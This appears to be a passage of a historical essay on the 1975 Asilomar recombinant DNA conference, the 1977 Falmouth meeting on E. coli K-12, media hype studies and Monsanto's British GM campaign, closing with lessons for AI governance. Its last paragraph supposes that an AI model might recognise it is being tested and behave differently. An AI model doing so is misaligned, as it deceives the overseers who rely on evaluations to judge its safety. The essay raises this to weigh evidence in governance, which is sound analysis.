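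On the third evening, lawyers told the scientists about negligence suits and the powers of workplace safety regulators. Fredrickson writes that this made them more determined to show they could finish what they had begun. The organisers spent the night drafting a statement, and the next day the participants approved it with only four or five hands raised against. Under the statement, most research could continue with precautions that depended on the estimated hazard, including secure facilities and "biological containment", the use of microbes too weak to survive outside the laboratory.

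One day later, NIH's new advisory committee adopted the statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. Because the scientists had warned early, they were largely able to write their own regulations.

The scientists had less control over how the public responded to their warning. NIH issued its full guidelines in June 1976, the same day the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, debated a ban that would have covered Harvard and MIT, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015). The council eventually made NIH's guidelines a city ordinance, which the National Library of Medicine's *Engineering the Genes* calls the first US law on recombinant DNA research. In 1977 Congress considered a bill from Senator Edward Kennedy that would have created a national commission with power over companies, which NIH's guidelines did not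 bind.

Some of the scientists who had raised the alarm later fought the legislation it inspired. Norton Zinder had signed the 1974 appeal, and Berg recalled him saying that people with "any guts at all" would tell others not to do the experiments. In 1977 Zinder lobbied New York's governor against a restrictive state bill, which the governor vetoed. That October, another signatory wrote that a House bill was unwise because almost all experts agreed that the standard laboratory strain could not become infectious.

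NIH's director, Fredrickson, encouraged this lobbying. In a letter complaining of a "hurricane of political action", he praised a correspondent for writing to Senator Alan Cranston and urged the correspondent to do more. The episode is therefore harder to describe as scientists influencing officials, since at least one official was also urging scientists to influence Congress.

Kennedy withdrew support for his own bill in September 1977, and Congress never passed such a bill. NIH substantially relaxed its rules at the end of 1978 and had removed most of them by the early 1980s. Asked about the original warning on television in March 1977, Berg said that "in that time and place it was the right thing to do", according to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?*.

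### Wright's argument and the Falmouth meeting

In *Molecular Politics* (1994), the historian Susan Wright uses government archives and interviews to compare policy in the United States and Britain. She argues that meetings of researchers, and the way participants publicised the results, changed officials' view of the hazard before the evidence justified it. She disputes the obvious explanation for the relaxation, that scientists found out the danger was small. In a related essay, *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy* (2016), she writes that the issue was settled "not through the resolution of technical problems" but through the interests of governments, companies, scientists and parts of the public.

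She begins with Asilomar, where participants treated safety as a technical question for biologists. Her best example is a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, where about 50 scientists assessed the risks of experiments with *E. coli* K-12, the weakened strain that most laboratories used. On 14 July the chairman, Sherwood Gorbach, wrote to Fredrickson that the participants agreed unanimously that inserting DNA could not turn K-12 into an epidemic germ. Ten days later *The New York Times* ran an item headed "No Sci-Fi Nightmare after All". The proceedings did not appear in a journal until 1978, after Kennedy had dropped his bill.

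Gorbach's letter answered one question about safety, but officials had several to consider.

| Possible harm | State of the evidence in mid-1977 |
|---|---|
| K-12 itself becomes an epidemic germ | Wide agreement that this was extremely unlikely |
| K-12 passes its new DNA to hardier bacteria | Some reassuring tests, but participants disagreed about the risk |
| K-12 makes a hormone or toxin inside someone who swallows it | Difficult to rule out for every gene |
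| A different microbe carries the new DNA | Mostly outside the scope of a meeting about K-12 |

Suppose an official attributed a quarter of the total risk to the first of these harms. Ruling it out completely should have reduced the official's estimate by a quarter, but an official who took the letter to mean that experts had found the research safe would have reduced it by much more. Rasmussen's summary of reactor risks had misled readers in a similar way, by leaving out most of the cancer deaths.

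Some gaps in the evidence remained in December 1979, when a Harvard microbiologist who took part in the NIH advisory committee's work objected to a plan to exempt most K-12 experiments from the rules. He told Fredrickson that weakened strains had survived in people at higher levels than expected. He also complained that nobody had tested whether they could pass DNA to the anaerobic bacteria that dominate the gut.

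Wright's critics can reply that the evidence did improve. British researchers had fed K-12 to volunteers and presented results at Asilomar suggesting that it was unlikely to pass its DNA to other gut bacteria. Fredrickson writes that one of the conference's working groups had considered how unlikely K-12 was to become dangerous, but that participants had too little time to absorb the group's report. On this view, Falmouth gave infectious disease experts a chance to explain what the molecular biologists had missed.

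Other evidence came around the time of the meeting or later. In 1977 biologists discovered that many animal genes contain interruptions that bacteria cannot remove, so a bacterium that picks up such a gene usually can't make the protein. NIH scientists then put DNA from polyoma, a mouse virus, into K-12 and gave the bacteria to mice. They concluded that the bacteria were much less infectious than the virus, though critics pointed out that some versions did cause infections. The polyoma results came out in 1979, so they can't explain why officials felt reassured in the summer of 1977.

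Later experience also supports the reassurance. Fredrickson noted that none of the hypothetical hazards had appeared in the 15 years after Asilomar. But it takes many accident-free experiments to show that a risk is low. If laboratories had done 3,000 experiments without an accident, the chance of an accident in each could still have been as high as 1 in 1,000, since at that rate a series of 3,000 would be accident-free about 5% of the time (0.999^3000).

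Fredrickson thought it unfair to judge Asilomar by what people learned afterwards, and the same rule should apply to Falmouth. The clean record since then shows that the reassurance was right, but officials in 1977 could not have used that record as a reason to believe Gorbach's letter.

The comparison with Britain gives Wright's account some independent support. Britain's advisory group included trade union representatives of laboratory workers, and from 1976 to 1978 its policy differed from America's even though both countries had the same science. The policies became similar again as worries about international competition grew. This convergence fits her account, but it also fits the view that both countries were responding to better evidence.

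The evidence in 1977 probably justified relaxing the rules for K-12 somewhat, and by more than Wright's argument suggests. But Gorbach's letter and the publicity made the agreement look broader than it was while Congress was deciding whether to legislate.

### Whether journalists create the hype

In 2004 Tania Bubela and Timothy Caulfield tested whether newspapers exaggerate scientific findings by comparing 627 newspaper articles about genetic discoveries with the 111 scientific papers they described. The articles came from 26 newspapers in four countries between January 1995 and June 2001, according to *Pharmacogenetics and the print media*, a later study of British coverage. Coders with scientific training judged whether each article went beyond the claims in the paper. The researchers also examined the headlines.

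| | Scientific papers | Newspaper articles | Headlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned benefits | 98% | 97% | 93% |
| Mentioned risks | 5% | 15% | 7% |
| Moderately or highly exaggerated the paper's claims | Not applicable | 11% | 21% |

This test gives little support to the common view that journalists are the source of the hype. About one article in nine substantially exaggerated the paper it covered, and journalists were nearly three times as likely as scientists to mention a risk. The enthusiasm in the articles was already in the papers. Headlines exaggerated more than articles did, but 62% of them contained no exaggeration.

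The method could not detect hype that began with the scientists, because it counted an article as accurate if it faithfully repeated a paper's inflated claim. Caulfield thought such hype was part of the problem. According to the Progress Educational Trust's *No evidence of media genohype*, he said that scientists were "under increasing pressure to make their research sound exciting", and that the media picked up the message surprisingly uncritically. He argued in *The Commercialisation of Medical and Scientific Reporting* (2004) that commercial influence on research can also lead to hype in the news. The finding by Sumner and colleagues that exaggerated news tends to follow exaggerated press releases also suggests that hype can begin before journalists report the research.

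The sample probably makes journalists look better than they were overall. It included only stories in respected newspapers that were tied to a particular scientific paper, so it left out tabloid scares and opinion columns. Stories about cloning or genetically modified food, where people were arguing about policy, may have been much less careful.

### Monsanto's campaign in Britain

In June 1998 the American company Monsanto began a £1 million advertising campaign in the British press to win acceptance for genetically modified (GM) food. The campaign targeted the "upper socio-economic segment" of society, according to edie's *Leaked memo shows "collapse of public support" for GM crops*. The advertisements praised the product and also invited readers to hear what the company's critics thought. In *Counter Spun*, Monbiot (1998) called the campaign "a masterpiece of Machiavellian subterfuge"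 and reported that campaigners feared they had already lost.

According to BioWorld, Monsanto's own polling found that the share of Britons who considered GM food unacceptable rose from 38% in October 1997 to 51% in September 1998, and the share who felt extremely negative rose from 20% to a third. (FWi's *Public are against GM food, admits Monsanto study* (1998) gives 35% rather than 38%.) Someone leaked the results to Greenpeace, which opposed GM crops. The Irish Times' *Genetic crop giants begin to feel the frost in Europe* quoted the pollsters as saying, "We keep thinking that we have reached the low point."

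By May 1999 many British food retailers had barred GM products, and Democracy Now!'s *Monsanto's Seeds of Discord* (1999) reported that the campaign had "backfired". The polls show only that it failed. It backfired if opposition rose more than it would have without the advertisements, but the first poll came eight months before the campaign, so some of the rise may have happened before anyone saw an advertisement. Comparing people who had and hadn't seen the advertisements would have been more informative, although it would have missed any indirect effect the campaign had by giving columnists something to attack.

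Opinion also changed for other reasons. Reuters Events describes a "perfect storm" that would have hindered any company, though it adds that Monsanto made avoidable mistakes. In 1996, after years of official assurances that beef was safe, the British government admitted that "mad cow" disease had probably infected people. Monsanto was therefore asking people to trust an assurance about food soon after they had learned that an earlier one was wrong. Prince Charles publicly attacked GM food in June 1998, and that August a scientist said on television that GM potatoes had harmed rats in his experiments.

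Later scientific reviews found no sign that the GM foods on sale were more dangerous to eat than other food. Monsanto therefore seems to have been right about their safety, as the scientists at Falmouth were about K-12, so accuracy can't explain why only the scientists persuaded their audience. NIH and many legislators trusted those scientists and wanted the research to continue. But British shoppers had little to gain from a crop that mainly helped farmers control weeds, and the company reassuring them was also selling it.

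Officials were initially more receptive to GM crops than shoppers were. When four government conservation agencies asked for a moratorium on the crops, Britain's agriculture minister replied that there was nothing he could do and doubted that "we are in the driving seat", according to Monbiot. But public hostility soon affected policy, and European governments delayed new approvals for several years. A company may therefore gain little by persuading officials if it doesn't also persuade voters.

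### Asilomar as a model for AI

Researchers often cite Asilomar when they discuss how to govern AI. A 2017 AI conference that the Future of Life Institute held at the same site produced a list of principles. When scientists and historians met there for the 50th anniversary in 2025, one told Michigan Public (2025) that Asilomar had become a "mythical sort of event" that people invoke in many different ways.

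The Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* uses the 1975 Asilomar conference to argue that oversight and innovation can be compatible. Biotechnology flourished after 1975, which is good evidence that a short pause and strict initial rules need not ruin a field. But the rules became less of a burden partly because the danger turned out to be small. If experiments had shown that *E. coli* K-12 could spread cancer genes, the choice between safety and progress would have been much harder.

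The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, commissioned a more careful comparison to check whether the popular story was true and what lessons it held for AI (*New report*, 2015). One question in the resulting study, *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), is how concrete the problem was before people became concerned. It was very concrete, since Pollack objected to putting a particular virus in a particular bacterium. A lab's warning that its model can find software flaws is similarly specific, but a warning that future systems may escape human control gives a committee much less to write rules about.

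Other scholars think Asilomar is a bad model even for biology. Benjamin Hurlbut and Sheila Jasanoff have criticised it for letting experts define the problem first, which leaves the public and regulators always catching up. The same criticism applies to the 2017 AI meeting, which was also by invitation. The biologists in 1975 not only explained an unfamiliar technology, as experts have to, but also decided which questions counted. AI labs have far more money at stake in that decision than most of the scientists at Asilomar did.

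NIH could enforce its rules by withholding grants, but private companies that didn't depend on those grants followed the rules only voluntarily. In 1977 the Commerce Department was discussing how to get them to do so. Most advanced AI development is similarly beyond the reach of grant conditions, so a new Asilomar conference would have no equivalent way to make its conclusions binding.

Biologists also had an easier safety claim to check. They could feed volunteers a weakened strain, E. coli K-12, and count the surviving bacteria. An AI model might recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, which bacteria could not do, so a reassuring test result from an AI lab is weaker evidence than a similar result for K-12.
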